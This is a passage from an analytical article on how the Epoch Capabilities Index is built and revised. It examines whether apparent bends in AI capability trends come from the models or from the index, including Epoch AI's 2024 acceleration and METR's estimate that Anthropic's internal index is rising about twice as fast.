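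Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on a new, hard benchmark, so nearly all the data come from the flat start of the curve. The first model to do well there may get an index value that is too high. When other models also do well, the benchmark's estimated difficulty may fall, which lowers the first model's value. A sharp rise at the frontier in one edition of the index can therefore look less steep in the next.

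### The same models in different editions

Epoch AI warns that a model's index value may shift slightly even if the model has no new results. The next table compares the September 2026 edition with an early edition that used 39 benchmarks and whose newest listed model dates from September 2025.

| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
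| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 122.2 | 121.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 127.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 (with extended reasoning) | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 (high effort) | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | Fixed |

"Slightly" is accurate for the older GPT models, which barely moved, but it understates Kimi K2's change, which equals almost five months of frontier progress.

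Most of the models between the two anchors moved up, possibly because GPT-5 fell relative to them. The published table can't show such a fall directly, because GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition. The other models would appear to rise instead.

These revisions are large enough to create a bend. In the early edition, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 is 17 points a year and the gain from o3 to GPT-5 is 19, so progress looks steady. In the September edition, the figures are 21 and 10, so progress appears to slow by half. The release dates and anchors are the same in both editions, and only o3's score has changed. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but any short series that ends near an anchor can bend in the same way when scores are revised.

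The scores of newly released models can also change. The newsletter Smol AI gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 159 around its launch in late July 2026, and the score in the September table is 161.6. Selective reporting is unlikely to explain this rise, because developers may publish their most flattering results first, which might make early scores fall later. Epoch AI acknowledges the risk of selective reporting and offsets it with its own tests and results from independent leaderboards.

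Some apparent revisions come from confusing two versions of a model. Globaia's November 2026 chart starts with GPT-4 at 122, dated March 2023. Epoch AI had the March version at about 126 in both editions and the June version at about 122. Globaia probably attached the June score to the March date, though a later re-estimate could also explain the 122. Starting from 122 instead of 126 increases the rise to 174 from 48 points to 52.

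### Changes in the rules

Epoch AI used to give each reasoning setting of a model its own index value, which could produce strange results. GPT-5 scored higher at high effort than at medium effort on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, yet its index value was 149.6 at high effort and 150 at medium, because the two values were based on different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI later switched to using each model's best results, as Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates Capability Index with stronger benchmarking method* reported.

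The new rule removes that anomaly but introduces a smaller bias. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at every setting and each test result has a random error of 3 percentage points. The better of two results averages 51.7%, and the best of five averages 53.5%. Recent models tend to offer more settings than older ones, so the rule can slightly inflate the index's growth even if the settings' results differ only by random error.

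Claude Sonnet 4.5's September value is higher than both of its earlier values, with and without extended reasoning. The new rule may account for part of this rise, but new benchmark results were also added and other models re-estimated in the same period. Kimi K2's value rose even more, although the early edition listed only one setting for it, so the rule is not the only cause of the revisions.

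The choice of starting date affects the slope too. Using models from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, or about 13 points on the public one. Adding the sparse data for earlier models reduced this to 0.42 units, or about 10 points. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extended the series back to December 2021 and warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The September 2026 analysis left out the earlier years again. Two Epoch AI charts can therefore have different average slopes even if they give every recent model the same score.

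Epoch AI says it may move an anchor. This would be less of a problem because it would change only the unit. For example, setting GPT-5 to 160 instead of 150 would make every slope on the chart 50% steeper.

### One number for several skills

A single capability value predicts most scores reasonably well. In Ho and colleagues' data, the curves explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining variation comes partly from noise and partly from differences in what models are good at.

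Some of those differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI analysis in which Greg Burnham looked for a few underlying factors that explain most of the differences in scores. The largest factor corresponded to general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

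When the index measures more than one skill, its slope can change even if each skill keeps improving at a constant rate. Suppose models' factual knowledge improves by 10 points a year and their use of software tools by 20. While tests of the two skills are equally informative about the leading models, the index rises by about 15 points a year. Once the knowledge tests are saturated, they have little influence, and the index rises by about 20 points a year, a third faster than before. The publisher of a weighted-average index has to announce a change of weights, but in this index the weights shift automatically as benchmarks saturate.

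The weights also depend on how the data are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. They would prefer to fit the curves to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only total scores are available.

As their main check on the choice of benchmarks, they dropped some at random and refitted the scale 100 times. The frontier's slope had a median of 0.54 units a year and stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. The estimate of overall growth is therefore fairly robust to losing individual benchmarks. But a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of skills, so the check is weaker evidence about what happens when one kind of benchmark saturates before the others.

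Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that large developers report results on with those they don't. If developers were training their models for particular tests, capability should look higher on the benchmarks they report. It was higher by 0.12 units, or about 3 points on the public scale, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that training for tests inflated measured capability, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

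A more thorough remedy is to give each model several capabilities:

expected score = logistic(*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ + *a*₃*C*₃ + *a*₄*C*₄ − *d*)

A version with four axes might separate abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools and older question-answering tests. Each model could then improve at a different rate on each axis. But with the paper's 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the analyst would have to estimate about 900 numbers from only 1,324 scores, and many different sets of estimates would fit those scores almost equally well. Choosing between them would require further assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is usually better than the last.

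Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. In its FAQ's example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. Each of these indices needs only two benchmarks from its field to score a model, so a single faulty or saturated test can distort its scores more than it would the general index's.

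### How much of the straight line comes from the unit

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It says absolute slopes are meaningless, but relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. This follows if the scale can only be shifted or stretched as a whole, because stretching just one part would change the relative slopes.

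If every distance above 150 were doubled, a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.21 would move to a difficulty of 170 and a steepness of 0.105. A model at 165 would move to 180. Its expected score would stay at 74%, because 0.21 × 5 equals 0.105 × 10. The frontier's growth above 150 would double from 14 points a year to 28, yet both scales would fit the scores on this benchmark equally well.

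Two things limit this freedom. First, benchmarks whose curves extend well to both sides of 150, as WeirdML's does, would no longer fit a single logistic curve after the stretch. Second, the prior favours similar steepnesses for all benchmarks, and the stretch would halve the steepness of the hard ones. This second limit is an assumption, since developers of new benchmarks may well choose tasks with a wider range of difficulty than those in older ones, and a lower steepness would then be correct.

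The logistic shape is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried a simpler curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Its predictions were about as accurate, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. But the two curves imply different capability scales. Going from 75% to 97% takes slightly less capability than going from 50% to 75% on the straight line, but more than twice as much on the logistic curve. A frontier that climbs steadily on one scale could therefore slow down or speed up on the other, especially where few benchmarks overlap.

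Estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, can provide a partial outside check on the index. For each model, METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability values and the logarithm of this time for about 60% of the models with both measures, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time.

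The check supports the ordering of the models and the rough regularity of the scale, but it uses the logarithm of time, which is another choice of unit. A frontier that gains 14 points a year rises in a straight line on Epoch AI's chart, but the same progress, measured in hours, is about a sevenfold increase each year.

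## Testing whether a change of slope is in the models or in the index

A bend that comes from the models should remain after changes to the basket, the edition and the choice of models, while one that comes from the index usually disappears under at least one of these changes. Some tests need only a list of dates, and others need every component score. Any of them can accept a false bend or reject a real one, so the results have to be read together.

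### Version dates and a fixed basket

The quickest test is to compare the date of the bend with the publisher's version history, including changes to graders and test settings. If the publisher changed nothing for several months on either side of the bend, a version change is unlikely to have caused it.

This test fails when the date of the bend is too uncertain. For the upward bend that Epoch AI found in its index in 2024, the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, about seventeen months. Artificial Analysis released twelve versions of its index in the seventeen months to November 2026, so a bend with an interval that wide would always match one of them. Finding no match is also weak evidence if a publisher changes its procedures without a new version number, as Artificial Analysis did with version 4.0.

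A stronger test is to recalculate the index for all models with one set of benchmarks, weights and graders. If the bend disappears, the publisher's changes to these caused it. An upward bend that remains is fairly good evidence of faster progress, because an index with fixed benchmarks tends to flatten as scores approach the maximum. However, such an index can also steepen without faster progress if the models start near zero on most of the benchmarks. A flattening that remains is only weak evidence of slower progress, because saturation could also cause it.

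The main practical obstacle is that few benchmarks suit both old and new models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) names this as the limiting factor in its analysis.

### Component by component

Converting each component's best scores to log-odds shows whether the trend also bends on benchmarks that still have headroom. Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark goes from 5% to 11% to 22% in successive years. The yearly gain nearly doubles, from 6 points to 11, but the log-odds rise by 0.85 and then by 0.83, so the pace is steady. If the last score had been 40% instead of 22%, the second rise in log-odds would have been 1.69, about twice the first.

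If progress in the models changes generally, scores should change slope at about the same time on most of the component benchmarks that still have headroom, not just on the nearly saturated ones. If only the coding benchmarks speed up, the models have improved faster at coding, and the index overstates how general the change is.

Single components are noisy, especially near the ends of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, going from five correct answers to six raises the log-odds by 0.19, more than a fifth of a year's progress in this example. Agreement among several benchmarks is therefore stronger evidence than a clear bend in one.

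### Leaving out benchmarks and comparing editions

Leaving out one benchmark at a time shows whether the bend depends on a single component. In a weighted average with a fixed basket, the components' contributions add up. Suppose the index slows from 12 points a year to 8, and a component weighted at 15% goes from gaining 20 points a year to gaining none. That component accounts for 3 of the 4 lost points.

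Removing a benchmark from a fitted scale requires a complete refit, because it changes the estimated difficulty of the others. When Epoch AI launched its index, it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would make this test much easier for outsiders.

The test can miss a problem that several benchmarks share. Removing one of four mathematics benchmarks changes little if developers train their models for all four, so the analyst should also remove related benchmarks as a group. The choice of which result to record also matters. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, they recorded the frontier's overall growth and the range of capabilities. Overall growth can stay the same whether or not the bend appears, so the stability they found does not show that a bend is stable.

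Repeating the fit on an earlier edition of the index tests whether re-estimation created the bend, as it did in the earlier comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. But the two editions share most of their scores and assume the same curve, so the test will not detect an error common to both. An edition published soon after the bend also contains few models released after it.

### One line or two

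The usual statistical test compares a straight line with a line that changes slope once:

one line: *I* = *α* + *βt*

two lines: *I* = *α* + *βt* + *γ* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *I* is the index, *t* is time and *τ* is the breakpoint. The slope is *β* before the breakpoint and *β* + *γ* after it, and the two lines meet at *τ*. The slope ratio is (*β* + *γ*) / *β*. To find *τ*, the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared distances between the fitted lines and the data.

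Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalise the extra flexibility. Two common measures do this:

AIC = *n* ln(RSS / *n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of estimated values, which is two for the single line and four for the broken one. Lower scores are better, and BIC penalises complexity more heavily than AIC does once there are at least eight points.

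Neither measure fully accounts for the search over possible bend dates. An analyst who tries thousands of dates will find some improvement in fit in almost any series. To correct for this, the analyst can simulate many straight-line series with the same data dates and scatter as the real one, search each in the same way, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

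The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes removing a random 20% of the points from METR's series a few thousand times and comparing one-line and two-line fits by BIC each time. Its author concluded that two lines clearly fit better, but added that the bend might come from METR's own methods. The exercise shows that the bend does not depend on a few AI models. It doesn't show how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance, because each reduced series keeps most of the original pattern.

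Two lines fit a smooth curve better than one line does, so even strong support for two lines does not establish that there is a breakpoint. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is also unstable when the earlier slope is small or uncertain. If growth was between 5 and 11 points a year before the break and 15 after it, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3, so any reported ratio should include an uncertainty interval.

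A few strong models at the end of a series are weak evidence of a new slope. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single model barely changes the best estimate of a trend. A strong result could be a fluke, a laboratory catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that the laboratory can't repeat. In all three cases, growth should return to its old rate with later releases.

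### The models that set the records

The first model in a frontier series always counts as a record, however weak it is, so the starting date can change the early slope. Including unreleased models can also change the estimate of progress. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of one laboratory's progress was higher than the laboratory's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

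Frequent releases are another source of error. If each record counts as one data point, a period with many small releases has more influence on the fit than a period with a few large ones. Epoch AI repeated its 2026 analysis with four ways of choosing the data:

- every model that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
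- daily values on straight lines drawn between successive records

If a bend appears under only one of the four selections, that selection probably caused it. A bend that appears under all four could still come from the benchmarks, because all four use the same scores.

### How well the search detects a simulated acceleration

Simulated data can show how often a breakpoint search is right, because the true trend is known. Ho and colleagues generated models whose capability grows steadily and then speeds up at a chosen date, for example doubling its pace at the start of 2027. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the original rate. They describe using 600 models and 30 benchmarks, testing each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discarding scores below 5% or above 95%.

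The researchers then fitted their capability scale to these scores, picked out the frontier models and searched for a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Larger accelerations were hardly easier to detect.

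The method also produced many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled its pace. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a positive result would raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

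Real conditions are likely to be harder than the simulation. The simulated scores follow the same S-shaped curve that the method assumes, so the experiment does not cover faulty answer keys or changes in test settings. It also uses a single sudden break, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

The method put a breakpoint in April 2024 when applied to real scores from 2023 onwards. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

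### Epoch AI's 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI examined the same bend on its public index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record. The analysts tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, excluding the first and last tenth of the dates, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
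| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines fitted better than one, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fitted better in 90% of the samples by AIC and in about 80% by BIC.

The evidence is weaker after accounting for the search for the best break date. The published AIC values imply that the second line cut the residual sum of squares by 42%. If the analysts had fixed the date in advance, a straight trend with independent random errors would produce an improvement this large about 0.7% of the time. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so the 5,000 candidates amount to far fewer independent attempts. Five such attempts would raise the probability to about 3%, and ten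 to about 7%. These figures are only a guide, because the errors in a series of records are not independent.

Epoch AI estimated all the scores together, long after April 2024, so a version change on that date cannot explain the bend. The benchmarks' release dates are more worrying. Ho and colleagues give dates for 39 benchmarks, most of which are also used in the public index. Sixteen came out before 2023 and only one between January 2023 and March 2024. The other 22 came out on or after 11 April 2024, which is three days after the estimated break.

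The match in dates may be a coincidence, but it suggests how the index could produce the bend. Older models' positions depend largely on the older tests, and newer models' positions on the newer ones. If the fit places the newer tests too far apart in difficulty, the index will overstate improvement among the newer models.

METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks, show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a critical essay, questions whether this is independent support, because benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their day and a shared measurement artefact might explain both accelerations. The objection is reasonable, but such an artefact would have to affect two different methods, only one of which estimates difficulty from the models' own scores.

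In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration again on its general index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. The analysts compared eight kinds of trend, including a straight line, a broken line and several smooth curves. The original study had not compared the broken line with a smooth curve. The analysts fitted each trend to the earlier data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated both steps.

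The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration under all four ways of choosing the data. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the analysis could not determine the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break.

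The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The mathematics index also shares benchmarks with the general index, so their accelerations are not independent evidence. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The growth rate before the break depends on very few models. Only six of the seventeen records came before 8 April 2024, and four of those fell within fourteen weeks in the winter of 2021–22. One of them, Megatron-Turing NLG, has an interval 33 points wide. GPT-4 later led the index for almost a year, a record run according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

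The next table shows the two-line fit repeated on two editions of Epoch AI's published scores. The break is fixed at 8 April 2024, and all series end in November 2025.

| Edition | First model in the series | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Original analysis | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
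| Original analysis | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6 |
| September 2026 | LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 8 |

LLaMA-65B came out less than three weeks before GPT-4 but scored 17 points lower. Starting with it adds a large jump to the early period, which raises the slope before the break. In every row, growth after the break is about 16 points a year or slightly less, and faster than growth before it. Changing the edition or the starting date therefore does not remove the bend, but it does change the "90%" figure. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, and this is true of the existence of an acceleration but not of its size.

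Comparing the editions also revealed a probable dating error near the break. The original analysis dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's record score of 132.3 to May 2024. Epoch AI's later edition lists two versions of that model, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. If the higher score is moved to September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the record in June instead, and the slope ratio rises from 1.85 to about 2.0. The error, if it is one, therefore made the acceleration look slightly smaller.

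### Whether reasoning models explain it

Reasoning models are the leading explanation for the acceleration. In the 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures that showed acceleration. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Other changes came in the same months, including more computation when answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

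A later estimate supports the same conclusion. Using data up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The timing doesn't quite match, because OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and after the end of its 90% interval. Part of this gap comes from the fitting method, which requires the two lines to meet. The frontier jumped by 6.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and o1-mini in September. The fitted lines can't jump, so the steeper one starts early to reach the higher level. The jump also helps explain why the slope is about 16 points a year when measured from April 2024 but 14 when measured from September, after the jump.

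Non-reasoning models also improved faster during 2024. The figure of 6 points a year comes from ten models, starting with GPT-4. Without GPT-4, the other nine, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, rose by about 11 points a year, much closer to the 14 points for reasoning models. GPT-4 set a record, so it belongs on the frontier, but the contrast between the two groups is fragile because it depends so much on one model. Reasoning models probably account for the jump and some of the faster growth, with other improvements already under way before they appeared.

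A change of slope in the models need not be permanent. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, suggests that laboratories may have been rapidly scaling up new training methods from a very low starting point. Progress would then slow as those methods became too expensive to scale further. The straight rise up to mid-2026 shows no such slowdown, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

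Popst also argues that AI help with research cannot have caused the 2024 acceleration, because AI coding tools became useful to researchers at least 18 months later. That date rests partly on anecdotes, but the order of events is plausible. A real acceleration in the models therefore does not by itself show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### The pattern each cause leaves

The next table shows what each cause of a bend would typically produce. Several causes can act at once, and the patterns then overlap.

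| Cause | Date of the bend | Fixed basket | Components in log-odds | Leave-out refits and other editions | Choice of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' rate of improvement changed | No regular link to version dates | Bend remains if there is headroom | Most components with headroom bend together | Bend remains | Bend remains under each selection |
| Components reached their ceilings | Often shortly before a version change | Flattening remains or gets worse | Components with headroom keep their pace; nearly full ones become unreliable | Bend shrinks without the full benchmarks | Bend remains |
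| Publisher changed the basket, grading or scale | At the change | Bend disappears if grading and scale are also fixed | No common bend within a version | Bend is missing from editions with the old rules | Bend remains |
| Set of models or settings changed | When coverage or testing practice changed | Bend remains | Many components shift for the same models | Bend may remain | Bend disappears with uniform settings and selection |
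| Chance | Any date | Bend may remain | Few components bend, at different dates | Bend comes and goes | Bend depends on a few models and fades as others arrive |

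## The upward bend in Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April 2026 it reported that the trend had bent upwards, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The bend matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Observers disagree about whether the models really began to improve faster and whether AI's help with research was the cause.

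### How Anthropic builds its version

Anthropic introduced the index on 7 April 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. The index, called the Anthropic ECI or AECI, uses Epoch AI's method but different data. Its fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

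Only a few tests and models connect Anthropic's internal results to the public ones. If those links placed all the internal tests 4 points too high on the scale, Claude models would appear 4 points too strong compared with GPT or Gemini models, but the gaps between Claude models would stay the same. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing Claude models with earlier Claude models than with competitors' models.

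AECI scores also can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch AI's index, because of the thin links and the private tests. A score of 160 may reflect a different level of ability on each scale, and one point may be a different size. Slope ratios are easier to compare, though they still depend on the choice of tests.

Anthropic treats each reasoning setting as a separate model and plots the setting with the highest index value, while Epoch AI now combines a model's best results from all its settings.

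### A bend of uncertain size in April 2026

Anthropic measured the bend by fitting two joined straight lines to the Claude models that had advanced its own frontier. It placed the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the best date, and reported slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The lower figure comes from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The slopes before the break are almost identical, so nearly all the difference comes from the slope after it. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before the announcement of Mythos Preview, so an error of 3 points in one model's score changes the slope after the break by about 18 points a year.

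The slope depends just as much on the date assigned to the model. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Using that date for Mythos Preview would roughly triple the slope for the same gain in points.

Anthropic had few tests hard enough to place its new model, Mythos Preview, precisely, because most benchmarks in the fit were below the model's level. The company named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It used the capability tests its teams already tracked, and acknowledged that this was a form of selection.

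Anthropic checked the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Both statements can be true if the line bent upwards in most of the checks but by very different amounts. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at first. It published no separate result for that test.

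The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

### The next models and the later estimates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored close to the old trend. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above that line, which is within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

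Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. Its lower score is consistent with Mythos Preview being an exceptional model. But it is weak evidence against faster research, because Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to Opus 4.7 in the nine days between them.

The new baseline also shows that the data only loosely determine the ratio. Dividing the April card's 28.8 points a year by 13.6 instead of 15.5 raises the ratio to 2.1 without any new gain.

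An argument over Epoch AI's public index added little evidence. Epoch AI had published no score for Mythos Preview. Todd wrote that outside analysts believed the model was on trend on that index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both claims relied on Anthropic's own data points. If so, the disagreement came from converting between the two scales, and nobody had tested the model independently.

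Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its research moved closer to a factor of 2 over the summer and autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

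According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives about 1.7. METR later updated the 1.7 figure with data from newer models.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

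METR found that Anthropic's index grew about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has grown about 29 points a year since, according to Globaia's report on METR's chart. The ratio of the two rates is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

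These slopes are almost the same as the 15.5 and 28.8 points a year that Anthropic estimated in April with the break at Opus 4.5. That estimate depended heavily on one model, but later models have improved at about the rate it implied. They have improved more slowly than the 67 points a year that Anthropic estimated with the break at Opus 4.6, so the top of its April range now looks like an effect of the short interval.

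Much of the argument depends on the unreleased models. As thezvi concedes, a reader looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos Preview and no change of pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

Including unreleased models can exaggerate a trend, however, if the models are dated inconsistently. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year, but older models are plotted at their release dates, three months after training ended, while the newest are plotted at the date training ended. The final twelve months of the chart would then contain fifteen months of progress, giving a slope ratio of 1.25 without any acceleration. A mismatch of this size could explain only part of a ratio of 1.9.

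METR's result also depends on its choices of data and method. Different choices produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. This range extends well below the confidence interval, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any bend. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

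Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not have settled the question either.

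### Why other developers' models lower the ratio to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations, which Globaia summarises. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, in which case part of its later growth was catching up and 1.4 is the more accurate figure. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would have inflated those models' scores and made 1.4 too low.

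A small gap between Anthropic and its best rival is enough to produce the whole difference. Suppose Anthropic and its rivals start level in March 2024. Anthropic gains 15 points a year for 1.6 years, then gains 29 points and takes the lead in the following year. If the best rival is 4.3 points ahead at the break, the combined frontier grows by 17.7 points a year before the break and 24.7 after it, a ratio of 1.4. On METR's first reading, the rival's 4.3-point lead was real ability, and on its second, it came from training aimed at the tests.

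The ratio could also have fallen because of how Anthropic builds its index. If the few links between internal and public results place rival models about 4 points too high, the ratio would fall in the same way even if no developer had led or tuned a model to the tests. Scoring more models on both sets of benchmarks would show whether the links are inaccurate. To separate METR's two readings, testers would have to run the 2025 models from several developers on new private tasks that none of the developers could have trained for.

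### The public index over the same months

Epoch AI's index gives a partial outside check because it does not use Anthropic's internal tests. The next table uses values from the September 2026 edition, except for Claude Fable 5.2, where it uses the November record that Globaia reports.

| Models compared | Period | Index values | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 130 to 146.9 | 13 |
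| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2025 to November 2026 | 146.9 to 174 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | June 2024 to August 2025 | 130 to 150 | 18 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 150 to 174 | 19 |

The ratio is about 1.8 for Anthropic's models alone, close to METR's 1.9, but only about 1.1 for the best models from any developer. Anthropic's models therefore seem to have started improving faster on the public tests too, while the best models across the industry kept improving at nearly the same pace.

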